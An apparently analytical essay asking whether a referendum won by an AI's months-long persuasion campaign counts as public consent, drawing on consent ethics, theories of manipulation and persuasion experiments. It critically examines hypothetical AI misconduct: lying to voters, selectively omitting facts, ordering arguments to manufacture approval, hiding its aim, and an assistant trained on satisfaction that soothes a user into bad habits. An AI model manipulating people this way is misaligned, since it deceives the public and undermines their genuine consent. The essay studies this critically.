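# Mass Persuasion of the Public as a Source of Collective Consent to AI Decisions

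## What it means for a public to consent to an AI's decision

Collective consent is approval that a group gives through an accepted procedure, usually a majority vote, and that people take to bind all its members, including those who voted no. Mass persuasion is one source's deliberate effort to change the opinions of a large share of a population. Politics has always had both, but AI systems that can hold a separate conversation with every voter let the persuader (the party trying to change opinions) reach nearly everybody. The persuader may also be the proposer (the party whose decision the public is voting on). Whether a vote won that way amounts to consent depends partly on political philosophy and partly on how persuasion and voting work.

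Suppose an AI system negotiates a bargain on a country's behalf and puts it to a referendum. The bargain is binding, and leaving it later would do the country so much damage that nobody expects it to leave. At first 40 percent of voters favour the bargain and 60 percent oppose it. The AI then talks to voters for several months. Everyone votes, and the bargain passes by 54 to 46.

Out of every 100 voters, at least 14 switched from no to yes (more, if some switched the other way). They make up about a quarter of the winning side. If they had stayed at no, the bargain would have lost by 20 points, so whether the public has consented depends a good deal on what changed their minds.

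### One person's consent

Most of the careful work on consent comes from medicine, where an operation without the patient's consent would be an assault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid if the patient is competent to decide, has the relevant information and agrees voluntarily. The philosophical article *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* links the information condition to authorization by requiring that a person who consents understand what she is authorizing.

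Competence is easier to establish than information, since countries presume that adult voters are competent. Lies about anything that matters invalidate consent, and so does deceit without lies, such as giving a grim prognosis in Latin to a patient who can't read it. But philosophers disagree about how much the patient has to understand. Some require comprehension, while others think a clear explanation and a fair chance to understand it are enough, so that a patient who doesn't bother to listen has still consented. This matters a lot for referendums, because few voters will read the text of a complicated treaty. Most honest campaigns would meet the fair-chance standard, and the AI's might too, but if consent requires comprehension, probably very few referendums have ever obtained much of it.

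Consent is not voluntary if it is coerced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual philosophical definition of coercion, which is getting someone to agree by threatening that, if she refuses, she will end up much worse off than she is now or has a right to be. An AI that only talks has not threatened anyone, but it may still have manipulated people, meaning that it influenced them through a flaw in their reasoning or situation and not through good reasons. Medicine offers less guidance on manipulation. A doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the start and the end of a prognosis has not lied, but it is an open question whether the patient's consent is still valid.

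How strict to be about consent also depends on the stakes. Nobody expects a nurse to explain the remote risks of a blood test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent grows as the intervention gets riskier and more controversial, and as the practitioner has more of a conflict of interest and less supervision. By that standard, the fourteen converts deserved a very careful explanation, because the bargain is close to permanent, the country disagrees about it, and the party explaining it wants them to agree.

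### A country's consent

Governments, though, change traffic rules in ways that affect how many people die on the roads, and nobody thinks they need each driver's consent. The bargain likewise binds the 46 percent who said no, even though a surgeon could not operate on them without their consent. In John Locke's classic account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), anyone who joins with others in one body politic takes on an obligation to submit to the majority. On this account, someone who still rejects the decision after the persuasion and the vote has consented at most to the way it was made.

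Consent works differently for voters than for patients. In medicine, a refusal has to meet a much lower standard than an agreement. A patient who misunderstands the facts can't validly consent, but her refusal often still stops the surgeon, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. A referendum gives a confused no and a confused yes the same weight. Someone who treats the original 60 percent as refusals in the medical sense will think the AI needed a very good reason to keep asking, while someone who treats them as voting intentions will see nothing odd in a campaign to change them. A patient can also withdraw her consent to an invasive procedure, whereas a voter cannot take back a vote. The next election usually makes up for that, but in this case it can't, or not on terms the country would accept.

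A vote can also have the same outcome even if some of the consents behind it are bad. Suppose the AI deceived three of the fourteen converts, who would otherwise have voted no. Without the deception, the result would have been 51 to 49, and the bargain would still have passed. If the AI deceived four, the result without deception would have been a tie. It is also possible for the procedure to be flawed when every convert's consent is sound. All fourteen could have excellent reasons for changing sides while the AI picks the date of the vote to catch its support at a peak.

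### Legitimacy and acceptance

If the 46 percent grumble but go along with the result, the bargain has acceptance, but it may still lack legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others. People confuse the two partly because social scientists have used the word "legitimacy" for both. The sociologist Max Weber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, called a regime legitimate when its people believe in its authority. Many political philosophers require more than that belief. A government may get everyone to obey it, and so have what the philosopher Joseph Raz called effective authority, without having any right to obedience.

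The distinction matters more for an AI persuader than for most rulers, because persuasion produces acceptance. If legitimacy were only a belief, a persuasive enough AI could create any amount of it, first by persuading people to accept the bargain and then by persuading them that the vote was fair. The political theorist David Beetham took the middle position that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. This has a similar problem, because the AI can also influence the beliefs used to justify its power.

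### Approval that people would give

An AI that is very confident in its bargain might prefer to skip the vote and appeal to idealized consent, the approval people would give if they were better informed and had reflected more. Immanuel Kant used a similar idea when he tested a law by asking whether everyone could have consented to it. Doctors do too when they treat unconscious patients in emergencies, presuming the patients would agree if they could.

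Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want after such improvement, as predicted by someone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should begin from what humankind as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences would matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 percent. Under such a scheme, neither the 60 percent who first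 opposed the bargain nor the 54 percent who finally voted for it would settle the matter.

Yudkowsky also graded these predictions by distance. At short distance, a person would readily agree once somebody explained her volition to her. At medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. He thought humans could safely rely only on short-distance predictions about each other, so if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that answer. A very powerful AI needed different precautions, he thought, but he didn't want it to argue its case. It would have "no moral authority", and nobody would owe it a change of opinion. He guessed that arguing with it would hurt people, who ought to invent their own philosophies. Direct voting would take over once people's decisions had caught up with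 their volitions.

An AI that predicts public approval might still hold a referendum, and even spend months on persuasion, because the law may require a majority. There is also a principled reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to A. John Simmons the view that a good argument for having a state shows only that the state is worth having, and that its right to rule particular people has to come from their actual consent. Similarly, under current law and common opinion, a competent patient's refusal of an operation would count even if a reliable language model predicted that she would be glad of it. Predictions can also be wrong, and a vote is the obvious way to check one.

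Persuasion makes it harder to test an AI's prediction that people would agree with its decision on reflection. If the AI gives voters a short, honest explanation and support rises from 40 to 54 percent, the prediction has passed a real test, and voters needed little persuasion. If the AI instead spends months persuading them by every means it has, we would expect support to reach 54 percent whether they had reflected or merely given in. The AI may sincerely believe that it only helped people reach a view sooner than they would have on their own, but nobody can tell from the result whether that is true.

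### The demand for public buy-in

Campaigners as well as philosophers want actual approval. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks). Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, gives the full text, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

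The two conditions are separate, so proof of safety would not be enough by itself. It is less clear how much the wider public cares about the buy-in condition. In the institute's US poll, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but that figure bears only on the safety condition. The commentator Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reported it as agreement with the statement, which is more than the poll found.

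"Buy-in" is also vague. The sentence sets no threshold or procedure for it, and no rule about how it may come about. If it means acceptance, a company could in principle obtain it by running a very good campaign. Most signatories presumably meant something closer to consent, but the wording allows either reading.

### Two first answers

Was the vote of 54 to 46 consent? One quick answer is yes, because democracy has always worked by persuasion. Burtell and Woodside (2023) open *Artificial Influence* with a line from the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who said that persuading your fellow citizens and then passing a law is what democracy is all about. They point out that candidates hold debates to persuade, and that political advertising came to more than $14 billion in the run-up to the 2020 US election. *Silent Spring* contributed to the ban on DDT, partly through a fictional story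 of a town silenced by pesticides. Hardly anyone thinks the ban lacked consent because a book had changed people's minds.

There is a good argument behind this. Discounting the fourteen converts treats the opening poll as the public's real opinion, and it is hard to see why it should have that status. The original 60 percent also got their opinions from somewhere, including earlier campaigns. Burtell and Woodside go further than Scalia, however. They expect AI to make it possible to persuade millions of people personally and at once, without the slow process of persuading some who then persuade others, and they doubt that existing political institutions are ready for it.

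The opposite answer is that a proposer who creates its own majority has consulted only itself. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist Altman (2026) imagines a European referendum in 2029 that passes with 58 percent after an AI has drafted the law, run the signature drive and sent each voter tailored messages. He writes that observers could reasonably wonder if they had seen a "technologically augmented coup". His case is easier to condemn than the bargain because its campaign uses invented personas and a faked recording, while the AI with the bargain need not lie. In his real example, the proposer is a government. In 2025 Hungary's government ran a non-binding consultation on Ukraine's accession to the EU, completed it within weeks, and used the result as a popular mandate for its existing opposition to accession.

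*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this worry mathematically. An elite wants a policy that is worth H to it and needs the support of half the public. Moving support from p to p′ costs c(p′ − p), which rises ever more steeply as the shift grows. An elite with no later votes to consider leaves opinion alone if it already has a majority. If it doesn't, it raises support to exactly one half when c(½ − p) is less than H, and gives up when the cost is higher. The bargain starts with 40 percent support, so the proposer gets its majority whenever c(0.10) is less than H. The voters' own view of the bargain affects the result only through that starting figure, so public preferences have become, in the paper's words, "something closer to a choice variable".

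The model applies to a benevolent elite waiting for opinion to catch up with a good policy as well as to a selfish one. But its conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the cost of persuasion depends only on how far opinion moves. If it is harder to persuade people to accept bad bargains than good ones, a vote still filters out some of the bad ones, and the defenders of persuasion still have a case. Experiments would have to test whether it is harder.

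Critics of the vote can also cite the philosopher Bernard Williams. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) examines his Critical Theory Principle, which holds that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. A state's justification is circular, for example, if it rests on approval the state produced by indoctrination. The principle fits the bargain imperfectly, since the AI talks and does not coerce. Williams also wrote of cases where someone's power is the only reason a person holds a belief, so acceptance could still count if a voter heard the AI's argument, checked it and found it good. Aytac adds that some people accept a state because its power over others is part of their own identity. Williams's principle discounts their acceptance, even though nobody has dominated them. A critic of the referendum therefore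 has to decide whether the fault is bad reasoning or subjection, because a vote might suffer from one without the other.

Defenders and critics can agree that 54 percent voted in favor and still disagree about whether a voter who changed her mind in a conversation with the AI has authorized anything. They also disagree about scale. Defenders see a great many ordinary conversations, while critics see one speaker doing an unusual share of a country's talking. The AI may have chosen whom to talk to and when to stop. Voters may have argued with one another, or each may have talked only with the AI. If months of that left them thinking alike, critics will say the 54 percent is worth less than it would be as a sum of separate judgments. The bargain also binds the 46 percent who dissented, more or less for good. Defenders think the dissenters simply lost a vote, but critics want to know what rules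 the AI was under while it was winning support.

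## When a persuaded person has still consented

One of the fourteen converts, whom we can call Nora, opposed the bargain, talked to the AI on several evenings and then voted yes. Nobody threatened her, and the law presumes she is competent to vote. If her consent is flawed, the most likely reason is that the AI manipulated her. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), but they agree much less about how to recognize it.

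The AI could have persuaded Nora in different ways. Suppose there is a sound official estimate that the bargain will eliminate 40,000 farm jobs. In a balanced conversation, the AI gives her the best true arguments on both sides, including the job losses, and admits that it wants her to say yes. In a selective conversation, everything it tells her is true, but it leaves out the job losses because it thinks the farm workers will find other work and expects Nora to give the figure too much weight. In a false conversation, it tells her that nobody will lose a job, knowing that this is untrue.

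Almost anyone would accept Nora's yes after the balanced conversation and doubt it after the false one, at least if the lie persuaded her. The selective conversation is harder to judge. An account of manipulation should get the two easy cases right and help with the hard one.

### What counts as manipulation

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits hardly any everyday manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It does fit subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it, since the customer buys a drink without having thought about it. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought it over. Even the false conversation doesn't bypass Nora's reason, because she may reason very carefully from what the AI told her.

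The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a looser version, in which an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. The philosopher Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, objects that people often reason badly without knowing it and pass the bad reasoning on. If Nora's brother persuades her with a hopeless statistical argument that he sincerely believes, he has hardly engaged her reason as he should, but he hasn't manipulated her.

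The philosopher Allen Wood offers another account, that manipulation undercuts or subverts a person's rational abilities. Christiano replies that it often uses a weakness without changing it. Nora can think as well after the false conversation as she could before. Wood might answer that "subvert" needn't mean "damage". He also describes manipulation as disrupting the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they were thinking clearly and without error. Nobody would endorse choosing on the basis of a lie, so the false conversation counts as manipulation. But the account then depends on what people would endorse under better conditions, which is hard to say.

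Christiano also discusses a third account, from Christian Coons and Michael Weber, in which a manipulator is indifferent to whether the other person ends up with a justified belief. He objects that some manipulators regret what they do, and would much rather give good reasons but don't expect them to work. He also objects that a persuader may give someone an excellent argument while being willing to use a bad one. Suppose that before the balanced conversation, the AI had prepared lies in case honesty failed, but never needed them. Christiano would call such a persuader manipulative, but he doubts that it has manipulated anyone on this occasion. That seems right for Nora's consent, because her vote rests on what she heard. The unused lies are still a good reason to check what the AI told the other thirteen.

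Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They compare two cases in which friends influence a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends parade martinis in front of him until he has one. In the second, different friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober without learning of the plan. Susser and colleagues think that only the second group manipulated him, although he made the better decision and the articles may have been accurate. He could take the open temptation into account when deciding, but not a plan he didn't know about.

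The usual objection to the hidden-influence account is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are manipulative but not hidden. Susser and colleagues accept that their account doesn't count these as manipulation. They say a guilt trip is coercion if the victim can't resist it, and persuasion by bad reasons if he can. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples have badly weakened both the hidden-influence account and the bypassing account. It also rejects the philosopher Robert Noggle's popular view that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something he thinks she shouldn't. Noggle's view handles the false conversation well but has trouble with the selective one, because the AI thinks Nora ends up believing exactly what she should.

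The hidden-influence account does cover something the others miss. Even balanced arguments could be manipulative if the AI posed as a neutral tutor and hid its aim of winning consent. Nora doesn't need to know how a language model works, any more than a smoker needs to know the psychology behind a health warning, but she does rely on ordinary assumptions about who is talking to her and why. Susser and colleagues point out that smokers would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put those warnings on the packets.

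Christiano doubts that anyone will find conditions that fit every case of manipulation, so he proposes one that is sufficient by itself. A wrongfully manipulates B if A moves B by a flawed process of reasoning, knowing that it works because B can't see the flaw or can't correct it. Their purposes must also conflict, so that without the flaw B would have gone in a direction A doesn't want. The flaw might be a premise that only A knows is false, an emotion such as fear or pride that interferes with B's thinking, or a hasty inference such as guilt by association. The regretful liar meets this condition, but Nora's brother doesn't, because he doesn't know his argument is bad.

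Applied to Nora, the accounts give these answers to the question whether the AI manipulated her.

| Account | Balanced conversation | Selective conversation | False conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict version) | No | No | No, since she reasons from the lie |
| Subverting reason | No | Only if exploiting a gap counts as subverting | Only if exploiting a gap counts as subverting |
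| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the AI didn't care how she was convinced | Yes, if the AI didn't care how she was convinced | Yes, unless the AI would have preferred good reasons |
| Hidden influence | No, if the AI's aim is open | Yes, unless she expects a one-sided case | Yes |
| Christiano's condition | No | Only if sound reasoning would have led her to no | Yes, if sound reasoning would have led her to no |

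The strict bypassing account gets one easy case wrong, and the indifference account can get two wrong, because its answers depend on the persuader's attitude rather than on what the voter heard. The hidden influence account and Christiano's condition do better, though they give different answers when the AI's methods were bad but Nora would have voted yes anyway.

### Leaving out a fact

Christiano's condition doesn't settle the case of the selective conversation. If the AI is right that the farm jobs are a minor matter, Nora would still vote yes if she saw the estimate and reasoned flawlessly, and the AI has only saved her from a mistake. If the AI is wrong, it has exploited a gap she couldn't see. But Nora has a complaint even if the AI is right.

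Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses almost exactly this situation. Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion. She doesn't mention some facts about fetal development that she knows, because she thinks they would wrongly make him wary of her strongly pro-choice view. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim. She sincerely thinks the claim is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it. She deliberately leaves that information out for fear that it will mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect this omission.

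Breakey thinks this is usually wrong because it disrespects Bob's consent and his autonomy, both as a thinker and as someone running his own life. Bob agreed to an argument in which he would weigh the evidence, and Anna has done part of the weighing for him without telling him. The practice also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", since it doesn't work if the listener knows about it. If the AI told Nora that it was holding back one figure because she would misread it, she would ask for the figure.

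Leaving points out can still be innocent. Nobody has time to mention everything, and Breakey allows a persuader to concentrate on the points she thinks are best, though this excuse gets weaker as a conversation gets longer. An AI that has talked to Nora on several evenings had time to mention the farm jobs. People also expect salespeople and politicians to present one side. If the AI introduces itself as the yes campaign, Nora knows to look elsewhere for the case against, but if it is the assistant she uses for her tax return and her doctor's letters, she has good reason to expect the whole picture. The AI might think its role was obvious while Nora thought she was getting advice, and Breakey holds that wrongful manipulation can happen through this kind of misunderstanding. He also notes that persuaders do better when they look like honest brokers, which gives them a reason not to correct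 the misunderstanding.

### Persuaders who don't mind whom they persuade

So far the question has been what one party knows about another, which suits a conversation between friends better than a campaign. For politics, Christiano adds a notion of objective manipulation, in which a person or group starts a process that exploits flaws in people's reasoning, and either intends or welcomes that people understand the reasons less well as a result. The process is aimed impersonally at many people, so it can be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of working on each of them, provided it works on enough of them in total.

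This fits the bargain well, even though the AI talks to every voter separately. Its conversations with Nora may be full of details about her, but it needs to convert about fourteen voters in every hundred, and it doesn't matter which fourteen. The notion is also useful for anyone who doubts that an AI can intend or know anything, because it is enough that the people who run the AI welcome what it does.

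Objective manipulation also requires that the target not be to blame for falling for it. If Nora had every means of checking the AI's claims and recklessly didn't, Christiano would treat her differently. But he thinks most voters can't do much checking. They have jobs and families, and it is reasonable for them to stop gathering information about politics once looking further takes more effort than it is worth. What they know depends heavily on what they pick up without looking for it. In his simplified model, employers learn a good deal about law and politics because their work requires it, and they learn more by talking to one another. Employees who just follow orders learn little at work, and so do their friends. The same message might manipulate one of these people and merely inform another. Whether Nora has consented may therefore depend on whom she could ask, as well as on what the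 AI said.

Changing your mind because of an AI can be rational. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna sets aside lies and bad actors and considers AI that gives people genuine arguments. If someone hears good arguments from a chatbot against taxing the rich more, thinks about them and becomes less confident that those taxes should rise, she has only responded to new evidence. She may have to trust the chatbot's figures, but she also has to trust people, who lie and make mistakes too.

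McKenna worries about who supplies the arguments. Most hard questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all, so people depend on what he calls the "marketplace of arguments". A person needs time to write an argument and get anyone to read it, while the owner of a persuasive AI can produce huge numbers of them in minutes. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the best systems, and they could end up deciding which arguments the rest of us see, which would be a problem even if they meant well. The point about cost is weaker now that anyone can download capable models, though reaching a whole electorate still takes money. His worry would still apply if AI turned out to be only about as persuasive as a human.

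This complicates the balanced conversation, in which the AI promised Nora the best arguments on both sides. If the yes side has produced thousands of arguments and nobody has had time to answer them, an honest survey of what is available will favour yes. Nora hasn't reasoned badly, and the AI hasn't hidden anything from her. Any fault lies in the society around the conversation, and it would be odd to say that such a fault cancels her consent.

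McKenna also doubts that ethical conditions on persuasive AI would settle many disputes. Any plausible conditions would include truthfulness and balance, but people who disagree about an issue will usually also disagree about what is true and balanced. His example is a vaccination campaign, which one person sees as public information and another as propaganda. A farmer who voted no may think it disgraceful that a conversation gave the 40,000 jobs only one sentence, while the AI thinks one sentence was generous. Such disagreement doesn't show that balance and bias are the same, but the AI can't be the one to certify that it has been fair.

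### The argument from reflective endorsement

A defender of the AI can grant all this and still offer a powerful argument. Perhaps the AI only moves people to conclusions that they would endorse if they thought about the matter properly. As premises and a conclusion:

1. If a person would endorse a decision after full and careful reflection, it makes no difference to her consent how she came to support it.
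2. The AI moves people only to views that they would endorse after such reflection.
3. Nora voted for the bargain, and the only objection to her consent is the way the AI brought her to it.
4. Therefore Nora has consented to the bargain.

This argument is stronger than an appeal to idealized consent alone, because Nora really did vote yes and the AI isn't substituting a prediction for her vote. It also escapes Christiano's condition, which applies only if she would have decided differently without the flaw. Christiano says something similar about pension plans that enrol people unless they opt out. Some people stay in through inertia, and he agrees that this manipulates them. But in most cases he doesn't think it wrongs them, because they would have chosen a pension anyway given plenty of time and a clear head.

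The first premise is too generous, because it would excuse the false conversation as long as a well-informed Nora would have voted yes. A surgeon who lies about the risks of an operation doesn't obtain valid consent just because the patient would have agreed if told the true risks. Susser and colleagues would reject the premise for hidden influence too, since their drinker endorses staying sober and they still think his friends manipulated him. The defender can limit the argument to honest and open conversations. It can still be used to answer the critic who thinks that months of honest argument from a very clever machine must have overwhelmed Nora's judgment. Whether that answer succeeds depends on the second premise.

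That premise assumes there is something Nora would endorse after full and careful reflection. Reflection can correct mistakes about means. If she wants more hospitals and wrongly thinks the bargain would close some, better information will fix that. But facts alone can't settle how much self-government is worth giving up for a hospital. Somebody has to decide whether the ideal Nora is calm or passionate, how vividly she imagines the farm workers, and whether she must make all her values consistent. These choices are themselves value judgments. The actual Nora may be torn over them or choose badly, and an improved Nora can't make them until somebody decides what counts as an improvement.

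### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose Nora hears two true arguments about the bargain. One is that the money from it would pay for hospitals that would save many lives. The other is that it would permanently prevent voters from changing some laws. She has never thought much about how to weigh lives against self-government, and whichever argument she hears first affects how she responds to the other.

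If she starts with the hospitals, she comes to think that government's main job is keeping people alive, and she gives lives 60 percent of the weight and self-government 40 percent. Starting with the laws reverses the weights, because she comes to think that a people should run its own affairs even at some cost. Suppose the bargain scores +10 on lives and −10 on self-government.

- Hospitals first: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, so she votes yes.
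- Laws first: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so she votes no.

In both cases she has heard everything, believes nothing false and is content with her conclusion. An AI seeking her approval will start with the hospitals, and can then truthfully say that she endorses the bargain after considering both arguments. An AI seeking her refusal could have said just as truthfully that she rejects the bargain after considering both.

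The defender may reply that this is only a bias towards whatever people hear first, and that careful reflection would remove it. That would be true if the arguments were evidence about a fact, such as the number of jobs lost. Each piece of evidence would have a right weight, and once Nora had found those weights, the total would be the same in any order. But there is no obviously right way to weigh lives against self-government. Averaging the two orders would give each value half the weight and the bargain a score of exactly zero. Reflection would then leave the question open, and the AI settled it by choosing which argument to present first.

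A better reply is that the order often won't matter. If the bargain scored +20 on lives, Nora would reach +8 by starting with the hospitals and +2 by starting with the laws, and she would vote yes either way. Reflection can have a definite result without settling every detail of a person's values. Hardly anyone would come to favour torturing cats, whatever they read and in whatever order. So path dependence is mainly a problem for close questions. That still hurts the defender's case, because the question was probably close for many of the voters who change sides after a few evenings of conversation. The AI could find out how many by varying the order of its arguments at random. If about as many people end at yes in every order, the second premise looks much better. If the AI always uses the most persuasive order, no one will learn whether the order matters.

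### Predicting an approval and then producing it

The AI can also make the second premise look true by predicting that Nora will endorse the bargain and then talking to her until she does.

Suppose the opponents of the bargain have an equally able AI. Of 100 undecided voters, the yes AI would bring 70 to a yes they sincerely endorse, and the no AI, starting with the same 100, would bring 70 to a no they sincerely endorse. Since 70 and 70 make 140, at least 40 of the voters would endorse whichever side reached them. In either case, 70 percent of the AI's listeners would agree with it on reflection. But the endorsements of those 40 would show which AI they had talked to and very little about what they had valued beforehand.

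Asking persuaded people whether they are glad of the conversation doesn't help much either. If Nora now thinks the bargain is good, she will think well of whatever led her to that view. People tend to be glad they changed their minds about religion, whether they joined one or left one. To avoid this circularity, the AI would need evidence it didn't produce itself, perhaps from similar voters who heard the same facts from someone else and had time to think.

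The problem gets worse if developers train an AI to obtain people's approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She sincerely approves of what the AI did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

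They model the problem mathematically, with a person whose preferences can change, including through an AI's actions. In their simplest case, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores an exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, n exposures total −100 + 100(n − 1). The total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three, so an AI maximizing this total will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

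If only Bob's final opinion counts, a single round is enough to make converting him the best plan, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives the score. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences is likely to give an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. Approval given only after a persuasion campaign has the same defect, because an AI that seeks Nora's approval next year can spend the year influencing her.

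The obvious remedy, judging by the original preferences, protects the original Bob. But if the AI first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule requires it to keep him one, and to bring him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The rule can also lead the AI to change people's preferences. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The AI pushes him to become one because that was his original ambition, and he ends up hating it.

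Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding which of a person's preferences an AI should serve, and none works well in every case. Some reward the AI for influence people wouldn't want, and others are so cautious that the AI may have to do nothing. The comparison includes Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as a scheme that serves one privileged set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues have no objection to that if it is the right set, but somebody has to choose it. We can't use the mathematics to choose it, because the same numbers can describe both unwanted influence and influence that people would welcome. For example, if the AI were teaching Bob the piano, and he hated practising until he came to love it, most of us would be pleased.

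One of the eight standards, their own proposal, allows the AI to act only if every version of the person that could come about would think the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. In symbols, a plan π is acceptable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every possible state of mind θ, where π₀ is doing nothing and EU_θ is the expected value of a plan as judged from that state of mind. Converting Bob fails this test because the original Bob objects. Any campaign for the bargain, even an entirely truthful one, also fails if the original Nora judges it purely by its outcome, because it helps to pass something she opposes.

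That seems too strict for politics, where people regularly try to convince those who disagree with them. But the original Nora could also judge the conversation. Many people who oppose a policy would still want to hear an honest case for it, even knowing that it might change their minds. If the AI describes its methods to Nora at the start and she agrees to hear it out, she has approved the process before it could affect her approval. She would probably accept the balanced conversation on those terms. She would certainly refuse the false one, and would probably refuse the selective one unless she knew that she was hearing only one side. The AI would also have to tell her that it had chosen the order of its arguments to get her to say yes. Her approval of the process is much weaker than a guarantee that she would endorse the bargain under ideal reflection, but unlike that guarantee, it is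 something the AI can obtain.

### Opinions nobody chose

The defender's last reply, which applies to every objection so far, is that outside influences shaped Nora's original no as well. Perhaps her grandfather lost his farm after an earlier treaty and the newspaper at home was against foreigners. She didn't choose those influences or the order in which she met them. If an opinion is hers only when nothing outside her shaped it, her no was never hers either, and the critic has no genuine opinion to protect from the AI.

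This argument is right that we can't require an opinion to be free of outside influence. Susser and colleagues agree that nobody is free of it. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is "part author" of her own life, which she can be even if her grandfather shaped her views. So the critic can't reject Nora's yes merely because the AI caused it.

It doesn't follow that the AI may do whatever her upbringing did. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He spots a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The rival was going to get bumped anyway, but that doesn't excuse Jones. Likewise, no one is entitled to use accidents and prejudices to influence people deliberately just because such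 things always influence them.

The example is a good answer to a defence of the selective conversation or of a carefully placed appeal to fear, but it is weaker against a defence of the balanced conversation. Teachers deliberately choose what to explain first, and nobody thinks their pupils' beliefs belong to the teacher. The defender can add that shielding Nora from the AI's honest arguments would leave her with whatever influences happened to reach her earlier, which is also a kind of lock-in.

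But a pupil can go on to meet other teachers, and Nora's upbringing didn't stop her from changing her mind about the bargain. A yes vote is different because, if the bargain passes, changing her mind will no longer make any practical difference. If she votes no, she can keep thinking, hear the arguments in another order and vote yes at a later referendum, provided the offer is still open. So when reflection could have led her to either vote, there is reason to ask more of a persuaded yes than of the no it replaced. The defender will say that offers expire and that refusing a good bargain can also do permanent harm. That is sometimes true, but voters would need to hear it from someone other than the AI seeking their consent.

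## How far AI can shift the opinion of a population

The AI needs about fourteen voters like Nora in every hundred. Whether it finds them depends on how many opponents of the bargain it talks to and how many of those change sides. Researchers know a fair amount about how well these conversations change minds, but much less about how many people would agree to have them, because nearly all researchers have paid people to take part.

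Expectations for political persuasion used to be low. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, so a campaign that needed to gain 14 points could not do it with advertisements.

### What one conversation does

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk about politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for a stance the researchers had chosen, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people moved 9.4 points towards the AI's side in the average condition. Conversation was also more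 persuasive than reading a 200-word message, by 41 percent with one model and 52 percent with another.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Models trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinion by about 1.6 points more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because of post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge amount of text. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained one model to predict which replies would change people's minds, had the persuading model write at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Such a model can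 run on a laptop, so others besides the proposer could afford one.

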